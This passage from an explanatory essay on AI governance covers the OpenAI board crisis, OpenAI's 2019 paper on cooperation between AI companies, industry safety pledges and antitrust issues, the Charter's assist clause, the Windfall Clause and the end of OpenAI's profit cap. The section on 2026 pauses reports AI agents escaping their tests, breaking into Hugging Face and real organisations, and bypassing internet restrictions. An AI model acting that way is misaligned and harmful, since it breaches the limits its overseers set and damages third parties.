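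In November OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The four members who voted to remove him included Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, a guest at the 2015 conference. According to press reports at the time, the board also asked Dario Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and he declined. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Toner and McCauley gave up their board seats.

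The directors have said that their main concern was whether they could trust Altman, so the dispute was not simply about safety. It still closely resembles the 2019 role-play. The directors had the legal power to dismiss the head of a leading AI company, and they agreed among themselves and moved fast. But they had not secured the support of the staff, who could leave, or of Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Toner and McCauley later wrote that companies could not be relied on to govern themselves when under pressure to make a profit.

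The network did better at supplying people. When the British government set up its AI safety institute that same year, it could recruit staff who had thought about the subject for years and already knew their counterparts in the companies. This is the strongest support for the hope of 2018, though the institute also had government money and a mandate that no conference could have given it.

### A small circle

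The guest lists show that these groups overlapped closely. Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Beneficial AGI 2019 Conference* (2019) names 11 participants with ties to the centre, including Bostrom and Russell as advisers and Barnes as an affiliate. Tallinn had co-founded both CSER and FLI, helped fund the 2015 conference, and been a director of DeepMind. People with so many common ties can agree quickly, but their agreement is weak evidence that outsiders would accept the same plan.

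The participants were also overwhelmingly Western. Eight of the 135 people in Puerto Rico worked for organisations in mainland China. In San Francisco, one of 53 gave a mainland affiliation, Tsinghua University, and two more came from Hong Kong. Duettmann and colleagues had acknowledged in 2018 that their "generally Western backgrounds" limited their view, and the Foresight Institute hoped to "expand and diversify" the group for 2020. Brian Tse, who chaired the San Francisco session on China, pointed out that few organisations in China worked full-time on AGI safety, so there were fewer obvious people to invite. That explains part of the imbalance, but not why Africa and Latin America were almost absent from discussions about sharing the benefits of AGI with the whole world.

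Nobody had elected the participants, and the public could learn only part of what they discussed. Gronlund published talks from Puerto Rico only with the speaker's approval, and published no videos of the workshop. There were good reasons for this privacy. Employees of rival companies would have been far more guarded in front of cameras, and in 2019 the meetings could not bind anyone to anything. Those reasons weakened as the participants gained power. By 2023 a few of them could decide who ran OpenAI, and when they did, they gave its staff and the public one short statement of their reasons.

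## OpenAI's 2019 paper on cooperation between AI companies

On 10 July 2019, about three weeks after the San Francisco meeting, OpenAI published *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, an analysis of what might lead AI companies to cooperate. The paper, by philosopher Amanda Askell, policy researcher Miles Brundage, and legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield, covers any AI with a large effect on society, so little of its argument depends on AGI.

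The paper had to explain why, if competition makes AI companies cut corners on safety, companies in other markets don't do it more often. Askell had taken up this question in a talk at Harvard that April, according to the Berkman Klein Center's event notice, *Having our cake and eating it too* (2019).

### What keeps other products safe

Askell and colleagues call development responsible if most people would tolerate the risk of harm, given how bad the harm would be, and if the evidence for that risk estimate is also good enough. A responsible company tests its systems, studies their likely effects on society, and delays or abandons systems that fall short. This takes money and time, and it can mean a worse product, such as a self-driving car with a speed limit, or no product, as when a company refuses to build a facial recognition system that threatens civil liberties.

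In most industries, spending on safety is worthwhile because customers pay less for a product they know to be dangerous, courts make sellers compensate people they have injured, and regulators punish companies that fall below a minimum standard. Drug companies also gain a lot from reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues think they don't race to the bottom on safety because these pressures have together raised the minimum level of safety to one that regulators and customers accept.

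All three are weaker for AI. Customers can't judge a complex model any better than passengers can judge the software in an aeroplane. Neural networks are hard to interpret, so the developer may not understand the model well either and can underestimate a danger in good faith. A regulator with the same gaps in its knowledge may be too strict or too lax. AI companies can also move to another country fairly easily, which tempts governments to compete for them with looser rules.

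Liability works badly when the victims are numerous, scattered or not yet born. Courts buy software that predicts whether an accused person will reoffend, but its mistakes harm the accused. If AI-generated material makes people trust online sources less, it's hard to say which company should pay. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost ten or a thousand times its value.

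The last reason applies if AI advances in sudden leaps, and perhaps also if it advances steadily but too fast for courts and regulators to keep up. Askell and colleagues imagine a company that gets more than a decade ahead of everyone else in tools for cyberattack and defence. It could profit by undermining its competitors or seizing resources, whatever its customers thought, and a lawsuit would come too late to help. Only checks made before the system exists would help much.

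### How competition makes it worse

Askell and colleagues use the mechanism from the 2013 race model, in which each developer takes fewer precautions because its rivals do. The developers' relative positions stay roughly the same, but their systems become more dangerous. This could continue until winning was barely worth it.

"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" calls this a collective action problem, a term it defines a little more loosely than usual. The stricter definition it adapts requires that each party gain by defecting whatever the others do, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The paper requires only that each party gain by defecting given what it expects the others to do. Its definition therefore includes the Stag Hunt, in which companies would gladly be careful if they trusted one another.

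The public sometimes benefits when companies fail to cooperate. In a price war, all the sellers would earn more if they kept prices high, but customers benefit because they don't. Pollution is different because it harms people outside the companies. Askell and colleagues want cooperation only where competition leaves both the companies and the public worse off.

### The five factors in numbers

The paper gives a payoff table with letters in place of numbers. The numbers here are invented, as an illustration, and show what one of two identical companies would get:

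| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | a = 10 | b = 0 |
| Company cuts corners | c = 9 | d = 4 |

Let p be the company's estimate of the chance that its rival will be careful. Askell and colleagues assume that the company will be careful too if pa + (1 − p)b is greater than pc + (1 − p)d. When a is greater than c and d is greater than b, as here, this rearranges to p > (d − b)/((a − c) + (d − b)). With these payoffs, the company must be more than 80% sure that its rival will be careful. If both companies put the chance at 70%, each expects 7 on average from being careful and 7.5 from cutting corners, so both cut corners and get 4 each instead of the 10 each they would get if both were careful.

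Five changes would each be enough to make this company careful:

| Factor | What changes | Value of being careful | Value of cutting corners | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing (p = 70%) | 7.0 | 7.5 | 80% |
| High trust: more confidence in the rival | p rises to 90% | 9.0 | 8.5 | 80% |
| Shared upside: more to gain if both are careful | a rises to 12 | 8.4 | 7.5 | 57% |
| Low exposure: less to lose by being careful alone | b rises to 2 | 7.6 | 7.5 | 67% |
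| Low advantage: less to gain by exploiting a careful rival | c falls to 7 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 57% |
| Shared downside: a worse result if neither is careful | d falls to 2 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 67% |

Shared upside and low advantage have more effect in this example because they matter when the rival is careful, which this company thinks is 70% likely. A company that deeply distrusts its rival would respond more to the other two payoffs, which matter when the rival is careless. Among suspicious competitors, protecting a company that is careful when its rival isn't should therefore achieve more than talking about the benefits of cooperation.

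Askell, Brundage and their colleague Jack Clark wrote a shorter version for the public, OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), which illustrates the factors with examples from other industries. It describes how the European Union made electronics manufacturers give up lead solder. No company had to fear a rival that kept using lead, because the rival couldn't sell its products there (low exposure). A company gains little from an unusual USB connector, since it won't fit other people's devices (low advantage). After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants, because a failure at one damaged them all (shared downside).

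The USB example doesn't apply well to AI, because a connector that breaks the standard is useless to the customer, while a model that hasn't had its safety tests still works. The lead example is better, but it depended on a government that could close a market.

### When trust doesn't help

If c is 12 in the first table, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. A company certain that its rival will be careful gets 10 for being careful and 12 for cutting corners. More trust reduces what the company loses by being careful from 4 points to 2, but cutting corners is still the better choice however much it trusts its rival.

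Trust can even do harm. If c stays at 12 but both companies cutting corners leads to a disaster worth −10 to each, the game becomes Chicken. A company then does better by being careful only if it is less than 83% sure that its rival will be careful. Above that, it does better by relying on the rival's caution and taking the risk itself. Askell and colleagues mention this exception in their footnotes, but it deserves more attention, because people who fear AGI expect mutual carelessness to be much worse than −10. Convincing companies of the danger may then conflict with convincing them of each other's good intentions.

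Askell and colleagues are more hopeful about cooperation when companies deal with each other repeatedly and can punish cheating, though very fast progress would leave few chances to do so. They also admit that real companies don't simply cooperate or defect. A company may spend a bit less on safety than it promised, or misjudge a risk and break an agreement without knowing it, and its rivals may be unable to tell.

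The paper assumes throughout that companies care only about profit. It rejects this as a description of real companies and warns that repeating the assumption can help make it true. It uses the assumption as a worst case, arguing that other motives rarely push against responsible development. A footnote adds an exception, which is that a company may release a system it thinks is worse than having no system at all if it expects a rival's to be even worse. This is plausible, given the distrust that led to OpenAI's own founding.

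### Four strategies

Askell and colleagues thought it was too early for detailed policies and offered four general strategies. The first is to spread accurate beliefs about the risks and what other developers want. Researchers who exposed bias in software for the criminal courts had already shown many developers the harm that careless work could do. Signatories to statements such as the Asilomar principles learn that the others share a concern.

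The second strategy is joint research on problems shared by all developers, such as creating data sets for safety research or countering fake video and audio. People who work together also learn who is doing what. The third is to open more of AI development to outsiders, such as by explaining release decisions or paying people who find flaws. Askell and colleagues recommend doing this in small steps that each side matches, so that nobody risks much at once.

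The fourth is to reward high standards and punish low ones. Governments can fine companies with low standards, and customers can refuse to buy from them. The paper also suggests an incentive specific to AI, giving careful developers early access to the newest computing hardware. This could be a powerful reward, but chip makers would have to put safety ahead of selling to the highest bidder, and the paper doesn't explain why they would.

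All four are sensible, but if law and liability are what keep drug companies careful, as the paper argues, the obvious stronger remedy is to build their equivalents for AI. The paper does predict an important role for law. Hadfield and Clark had proposed a market in which governments license private regulators and companies choose between them.

### Coming first, and continuing to compete

The argument so far assumes that companies benefit from being first, but Askell and colleagues accept that they may not. A company that enters later can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and wait until the rules are clear. Some economists think late entrants usually do better. Askell and colleagues therefore present the paper as an analysis of pessimistic cases with at least a moderate first-mover advantage, rather than a forecast. The race also needn't have an endpoint, since companies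 may hurry simply to stay ahead.

Later events are consistent with a moderate advantage from being first. OpenAI's ChatGPT became the first chatbot to reach a mass public in November 2022 and kept a very large audience, but several competitors soon matched the models behind it. The lead has since changed many times. Close competition is the unfavourable case in the paper, as it was in the 2013 model.

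Askell and colleagues argued that companies could cooperate while still competing. Each would still try to build the best systems while keeping its spending on safety at an acceptable level. This distinction is clear enough when safety requires a testing budget, but it blurs when safety requires delay, because a company that holds back a model for three months also competes less during that time.

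### Parallel promises, 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safety of the most advanced models. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum has funded safety research, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. This work matches the paper's second strategy almost exactly, and requires little that would slow a member down.

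At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI of China, promised more. They said they would publish the level at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Each company set its own threshold and judged for itself whether a model exceeded it, so these were parallel promises rather than an agreement among the companies.

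They also did not protect a company that kept its word when others didn't. In April 2025 OpenAI addressed that problem in its own safety policy, which now allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One careless company could therefore lower the standard elsewhere, although OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed.

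### Employees and executives ask for a slowdown

By 2026 the leading companies thought they might be close to automating AI research. In July more than a thousand of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. It says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The number of signatories later passed 1,200.

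The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the letter's signatories included senior people such as Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. But the signatories didn't agree on much beyond the text. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought planning was better than panic. John Schulman of Thinking Machines valued the letter mainly for making it common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Creating that common knowledge is the first strategy in OpenAI's 2019 paper, and probably the most that a letter from employees could achieve.

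On 12 September Amodei went further in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* quotes him as writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, setting common safety standards, and coordinating the rate of progress internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal unilaterally. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the essay.

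This was a small positive spiral of the kind Askell and colleagues had described, in which one company takes a step and another matches it. The companies matched each other on access for evaluators, but nobody announced a shared limit on capabilities. In the first week of October, Anthropic released a cheaper model and OpenAI began a wide rollout of GPT-6 in ChatGPT. These launches show that the companies were still competing hard for customers, but they don't prove bad faith, because a cheap model for everyday work isn't necessarily an advance in capability.

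According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wanted each company to take responsibility for its own products. When a large competitor stays out, the companies that do coordinate are more exposed.

### Would it be legal?

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition, and critics called the September understanding a cartel. The 2019 paper had addressed antitrust in one clause, which said that joint research must comply with the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2000. That was nearly enough for the kind of cooperation the paper envisaged, but an agreement on the pace of development is much harder to defend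 because it would limit how quickly customers get better products.

AI developers knew this and asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together, as Law360 reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that some senators had tried to put an exemption into the annual defence bill. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the developers' request a ruse. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies would be protecting themselves from new competitors.

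One reply is that safety work needs no antitrust exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who formerly ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 precedent in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, as distinct from information about prices, costs or plans. It warns that this doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

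Another reply is to ask for official guidance. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a panel of antitrust experts. Most oppose an exemption but would welcome guidance, and one points out that industries have used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards before. Another cites a 1978 Supreme Court case about a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to weigh that argument against the loss of competition.

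Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Lent and Schwartz (2026) report in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* that the department relaunched this service in July 2026 and four weeks later withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987. A developer could therefore get an answer that the department might later withdraw. The agencies are also rewriting the 2000 guidelines, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

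The antitrust objection therefore doesn't affect most of the 2019 paper's argument, but it is serious for a private agreement to slow down. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit over alleged coordination among leading developers to slow the technology. The safest way to avoid the problem is for a government to set the limit, because companies that separately obey a law have not made an agreement with each other. A law also binds companies that would never have signed an agreement.

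### The pauses of 2026

Companies did stop some work in 2026, but each acted alone after something had gone wrong. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI concluded that the agents had been looking for the solutions to the test. On 18 August, the company announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

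Anthropic found that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. The company reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Then, on 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training bypassed its internet restrictions. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes the broader pause that followed, which covered training, evaluation and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models.

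None of these pauses depended on what a rival did, so they weren't cooperation in the paper's sense. Accidents may have made them possible anyway by changing the values in the payoff table. If an accident makes cutting corners 5 points worse for a company whatever its rival does, c falls from 9 to 4 and d from 4 to −1, and being careful is the better choice even without trust. The pauses are good evidence that a company will stop when it can see the danger to itself, but much weaker evidence that it will stop when the danger falls mainly on other people or hasn't yet caused an accident.

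### A standards body without a government

The nearest thing to a joint step was a plan for a new standards body. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers and is overseen by a federal agency. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies now planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

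The provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). According to 李's Chinese account of the plan, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, SAFA would support outside tests before release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should meet their earlier promises, and accredit auditors. The White House had drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

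Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry feared that SAFA would shut smaller competitors out of writing the rules. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, since companies sometimes respond to public concern by founding a new one.

SAFA's bigger weakness may be its lack of an outside enforcer, a problem Askell and colleagues had already identified. They compared INPO with Responsible Care, a voluntary programme in the American chemical industry that most observers rate as less successful. INPO has probably done better because a federal regulator backs it and can punish a plant that ignores it. SAFA would begin without such a regulator. It appears not to have launched by the end of November.

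A wider group made a weaker promise on 29 September, when President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes it as voluntary and without penalties. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Meta's signature is notable after Zuckerberg's refusal, although the accord doesn't limit anyone's pace. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that the accord may still have some force because the FTC could act against a company that breaks a public promise.

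In November the more promising activity was in Congress. Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan, one of the two sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, was rewriting the bill to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. If the bill passed, a careful developer would have less to fear from careless American rivals and wouldn't need to trust them.

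## Promises made in advance: the OpenAI Charter and the Windfall Clause

In 2018, no law protected a careful AI company from careless rivals, and few people expected one soon. But a company that wanted its competitors to slow down could make promises about its own future conduct. In its Charter, OpenAI promised to drop out of a race to AGI under certain conditions. Researchers at GovAI then designed the Windfall Clause, a contract that would require the winner of such a race to give away part of its profits.

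### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI wrote in its April 2018 charter that it feared late-stage AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

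The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also says OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else build AGI that benefits everyone, so stopping need not count as failure. But another principle says OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to have any influence, because advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI's staff therefore had to try to stay in front but be ready to stop if they fell behind.

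The 2013 race model illustrates what the clause could achieve. In the earlier case of two companies with the leader ahead by 0.2, the fear of being overtaken limits the leader's precautions. The leader can take every precaution if it believes the follower will stop, and the chance of disaster then falls to zero. But the follower could break its promise and win by taking slightly less care than the leader, with a safety level just under 0.8.

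| Follower's enmity (e) | Leader's safety level without the promise | Chance of disaster without the promise | Follower's gain from breaking the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% | just under 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | just under 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | just under 0.8 |

The promise would do the most good when e is 1, but a follower with that much enmity would hardly call the leader value-aligned, so the clause wouldn't apply. The clause fits low enmity much better. The follower then has little reason to cheat, but the race was also already less dangerous. Removing a 20% risk of catastrophe would still be a huge achievement.

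The promise was also one-sided. OpenAI's rivals had not promised to stop competing if OpenAI was in the lead, so the clause gave OpenAI no protection in that case.

### Who would judge the conditions

Suppose OpenAI thinks a rival has a 55% chance of building AGI within two years. The rival's staff put the chance at only 30%, because they know about a failed training run that they have kept quiet. The Charter's typical trigger has then been met on OpenAI's estimate but not on the rival's. The Charter names no outside judge, so in practice OpenAI decides.

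"Value-aligned" is harder still, since the Charter doesn't specify whose values. Many Americans would refuse to apply the term to a laboratory close to the Chinese government, however good its safety record. Outsiders could more easily judge whether a project was safety-conscious, by looking at its tests and its spending on precautions, but they would still need to agree on how much was enough.

A company that has spent billions of dollars on a project has a strong incentive to conclude, perhaps sincerely, that its rival is a little too careless or a few months behind. If several developers are close together, two rivals might also meet the conditions at once, and the Charter doesn't specify which one OpenAI should help.

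### A contract to share the winnings

The Windfall Clause, one of the better developed ideas on the Puerto Rico project list, concerns what happens after someone wins the race to develop AGI. *The Windfall Clause* (2019), a conference paper, describes it as an advance commitment by AI firms to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits, meaning profits that a firm could earn only through an AI breakthrough that transformed the economy. A longer report, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), worked out how such a contract might operate.

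The company would sign a contract with a distributor, the organisation that would receive the money and pass it on. The distributor could sue if the company didn't pay. American courts are often reluctant to enforce a bare promise to make a gift, but they treat promises to charities more favourably. The distributor could also promise something in return, such as publicising the company's generosity, which would make the agreement an ordinary binding contract.

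Company directors must act in the interests of the corporation, so shareholders might object to signing the clause. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, require donations to be "reasonable" and use as a guide the tax rule that limits deductions for donations to 10% of taxable income. A windfall payment could exceed that limit. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the decision as of the day of signing, when a windfall is unlikely and far off. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was valued at $100 million. He eventually made over $5.3 billion from them before tax. Paying him that much in 2005 would have been absurd, but granting the options was probably a reasonable gamble.

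The illustrative schedule works like income tax bands. It measures a company's annual profits before tax against gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year:

| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of the profits in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% |

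A company with profits equal to 2% of gross world product would owe nothing on the first 0.1%. On the next 0.9% it would owe 1%, or 0.009% of gross world product, and on the remaining 1% it would owe 20%, or 0.2%. The total is 0.209% of gross world product, about 10% of the company's profits. If the world economy produced $100 trillion a year, somewhat less than it does today, the company would earn $2 trillion and give away $209 billion.

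In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues found only one firm, the oil company Saudi Aramco, with profits above the 0.1% line. Several technology companies now earn more than $100 billion a year before tax, putting them near or above that line. A company earning $120 billion in a $100 trillion economy would owe $200 million. The schedule includes such small payments to get both sides used to the arrangement and to make it harder for the company to claim later that it had never meant to be bound.

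### How much would it weaken the motive to race?

If the winner shares its gains, losing is less frightening. In the terms of the 2013 model, sharing should lower enmity. It also resembles the "shared upside" in OpenAI's paper on cooperation. But a company earning 2% of gross world product would still keep about 90% of its profits, and even in the top band it would keep half of every additional dollar. O'Keefe and colleagues designed it this way so that companies would always have a reason to earn more. The losing company's shareholders would also get no special compensation.

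The clause might do more to reassure governments, since a country without a leading AI company would have some claim on the proceeds. But $209 billion, roughly what rich governments gave in foreign aid in 2024, is only about $25 for each of the world's 8.2 billion people. That is far too little to serve as the "unemployability insurance" that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped for, though the total would help a great deal if the distributor spent it on the poorest people.

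The clause also leaves the winner in control of its AI, and O'Keefe and colleagues explicitly set aside the question of who should control it. A government that fears a rival's military power, or a company that distrusts a competitor's judgment, would therefore have nearly as much reason to race as before.

### The price of promising early

O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the cost of signing the Windfall Clause for a hypothetical company that, in 2019, has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it earned that much, it would owe about $488 billion a year. They discount future payments at 10% a year and allow for the 99% chance of owing nothing, which brings the cost in 2019 to about $650 million. That is about 60% more than the largest American corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

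The low cost depends almost entirely on the windfall being distant and unlikely. If the company had a 30% chance of the same profits starting in ten years, the same method would give a cost of about $510 billion. O’Keefe and colleagues were therefore right to warn that "the clock is ticking", since companies would be most willing to sign before they knew whether they would earn the windfall.

But this also weakens the clause as evidence of good intentions. O'Keefe and colleagues call signing a "convincing, costly signal", yet they reassure directors that it costs very little. Rivals can learn only a little from a cheap promise made in 2020 about what the company will do when keeping it becomes expensive. A binding contract is meant to solve this problem by holding the company to its promise even if it later changes its mind, so the clause depends heavily on enforcement.

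### Ways out of the contract

A company that owed hundreds of billions of dollars would be among the most powerful organisations in the world. It could overwhelm the distributor's lawyers, look for loopholes, or bribe and threaten officials. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts with a strong record of enforcement, giving the distributor an ownership stake, and making the company pay the distributor's legal fees. The distributor could also have access to any AI that would give the company an advantage in court. These measures would help against a company that exploits the law but would do little against one strong enough to ignore it, a possibility that O'Keefe and colleagues admit they can't rule out.

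A more ordinary danger is that a company would move its profits elsewhere. The contract could bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries worldwide, including earnings that tax law might let it keep abroad untaxed. The company couldn't legally give all its profits to shareholders before paying what it owed under the contract, because dividends must come from what remains after its debts. If it sold its AI to a company outside the contract, the sale price would count as profit. The seller's shareholders would gain only if the buyer paid more than the technology was worth to the seller.

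That reply works for a finished technology with a market price, but it doesn't cover researchers who leave years earlier to start a company that hasn't signed a windfall clause. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in this way, though not to avoid such a clause, and their new company soon competed at the frontier.

Investors might also prefer companies that hadn't signed, which would put more public-spirited competitors at a disadvantage. O'Keefe and colleagues propose letting companies pay the distributor in shares rather than cash. A company could then sell new investors preferred shares, whose holders would receive windfall profits before the distributor. This protects fundraising, but a company that raised a lot of money this way would leave much less for the public. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that if the clause can't avoid harmful incentives, it may not be worth pursuing.

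### Who would hand out the money

O'Keefe and colleagues sketched three possible distributors. A fund run by experts would make grants wherever they did the most good. Its managers would be in different countries, and none could approve grants that mainly benefited their own country. A Windfall Trust would treat every living person as an equal beneficiary. An "AI for Good" fund would pay for teams that used AI to pursue development goals already agreed at the United Nations.

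Each plan trades legitimacy against effectiveness. Experts might save more lives per dollar, but few people would have had a part in choosing them. Equal payments are easy to defend in public, but they would give a Swiss banker the same $25 as a Malawian farmer. O'Keefe and colleagues left the choice open and suggested that elected managers or international organisations could have a say.

Governments could instead tax the windfall and let voters decide how to spend it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation is often more legitimate and may be harder to avoid. They prefer the clause in some circumstances because a national government would spend most of the money at home, and because a company might accept a voluntary promise that improved its reputation. They would let a well-designed global tax replace the clause.

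Waiting until the profits arrive also has risks. The Belgian mining company Union Minière made huge profits from Congolese uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946 it offered the colonial government money for social welfare, but the governor refused because he didn't want people to notice how large the profits were.

No leading AI developer appears to have signed a windfall clause. *Democratising AI* (2023) still treated it as a proposal, a middle way for cases where taxation might not be enough. The Future of Life Institute has since researched the legal and financial design of a Windfall Trust, which begins to address who would receive the money. O'Keefe moved to OpenAI, which had helped pay for the report. OpenAI's own device for limiting extreme profits did not last.

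### The end of OpenAI's profit cap

When OpenAI set up a for-profit company in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described the cap as a way to avoid chasing unlimited value and risking the release of something catastrophic, and cited the Charter's assistance clause as serving a similar purpose.

A limit of 100 times is so high that it would hardly affect a company's behaviour until the company was enormously profitable, but it did matter to investors who hoped for such profits. According to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*, investors provided $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company without profit caps.

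OpenAI restructured in October 2025, after reaching an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its investors now hold ordinary shares with no limit on their returns. Dagens' *OpenAI drops ‘safely’ from mission statement after for-profit restructuring* reports that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation holds a 26% stake and Microsoft about 27%.

The Foundation didn't simply lose by this. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion with a cap of 100 times, and that the non-profit received nothing until they had taken out the full $1 trillion. The real terms were more complicated, but the comparison shows what changed:

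| Total paid out over the company's life | Non-profit's share under the cap | Non-profit's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | about $350 billion |
| $4 trillion | $3 trillion | about $1 trillion |

On these figures, the Foundation does better under the new structure if OpenAI is merely one of the most successful companies in history, but much worse if it earns the kind of windfall the cap was supposed to share.

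### Does the Charter's clause still stand?

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published five new principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which doesn't mention stopping for another project. OpenAI expects that it will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could lead to a joint pause, but the document sets no trigger for one and doesn't require any company to stop competing.

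Desmarais (2026) concluded in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that OpenAI would no longer step aside. This goes slightly too far, because the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June with the clause intact. But in the same month, OpenAI (2026) said in a policy agenda that the five new principles guided its work. Altman had promised to be open about when, how and why the company's principles changed, yet his document doesn't explain what happened to the clause. A competitor could therefore hardly rely on OpenAI to step aside.

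A serious argument for abandoning the clause is that two leading laboratories joining forces may end up with more power than anyone should have. Altman rejects a future in which a few companies control superintelligence in his principles, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, likewise presents competition as protection against concentrated power. It also calls for shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI now puts more weight on rules for everyone than on its own willingness to withdraw.

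OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the Charter's conditions. The clause assumed that the leading project would want OpenAI's help. In November 2023, OpenAI's board approached Anthropic about a merger. This looked a little like an offer of assistance, but it resulted from the dispute over Altman, and Anthropic declined.

OpenAI may also come to regard the clause as obsolete, since no rival can build AGI first if OpenAI has already built it. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." He said he personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI, though he also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The launch materials didn't show that the model met the Charter's definition, and they left out OpenAI's own test of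 economically valuable work.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

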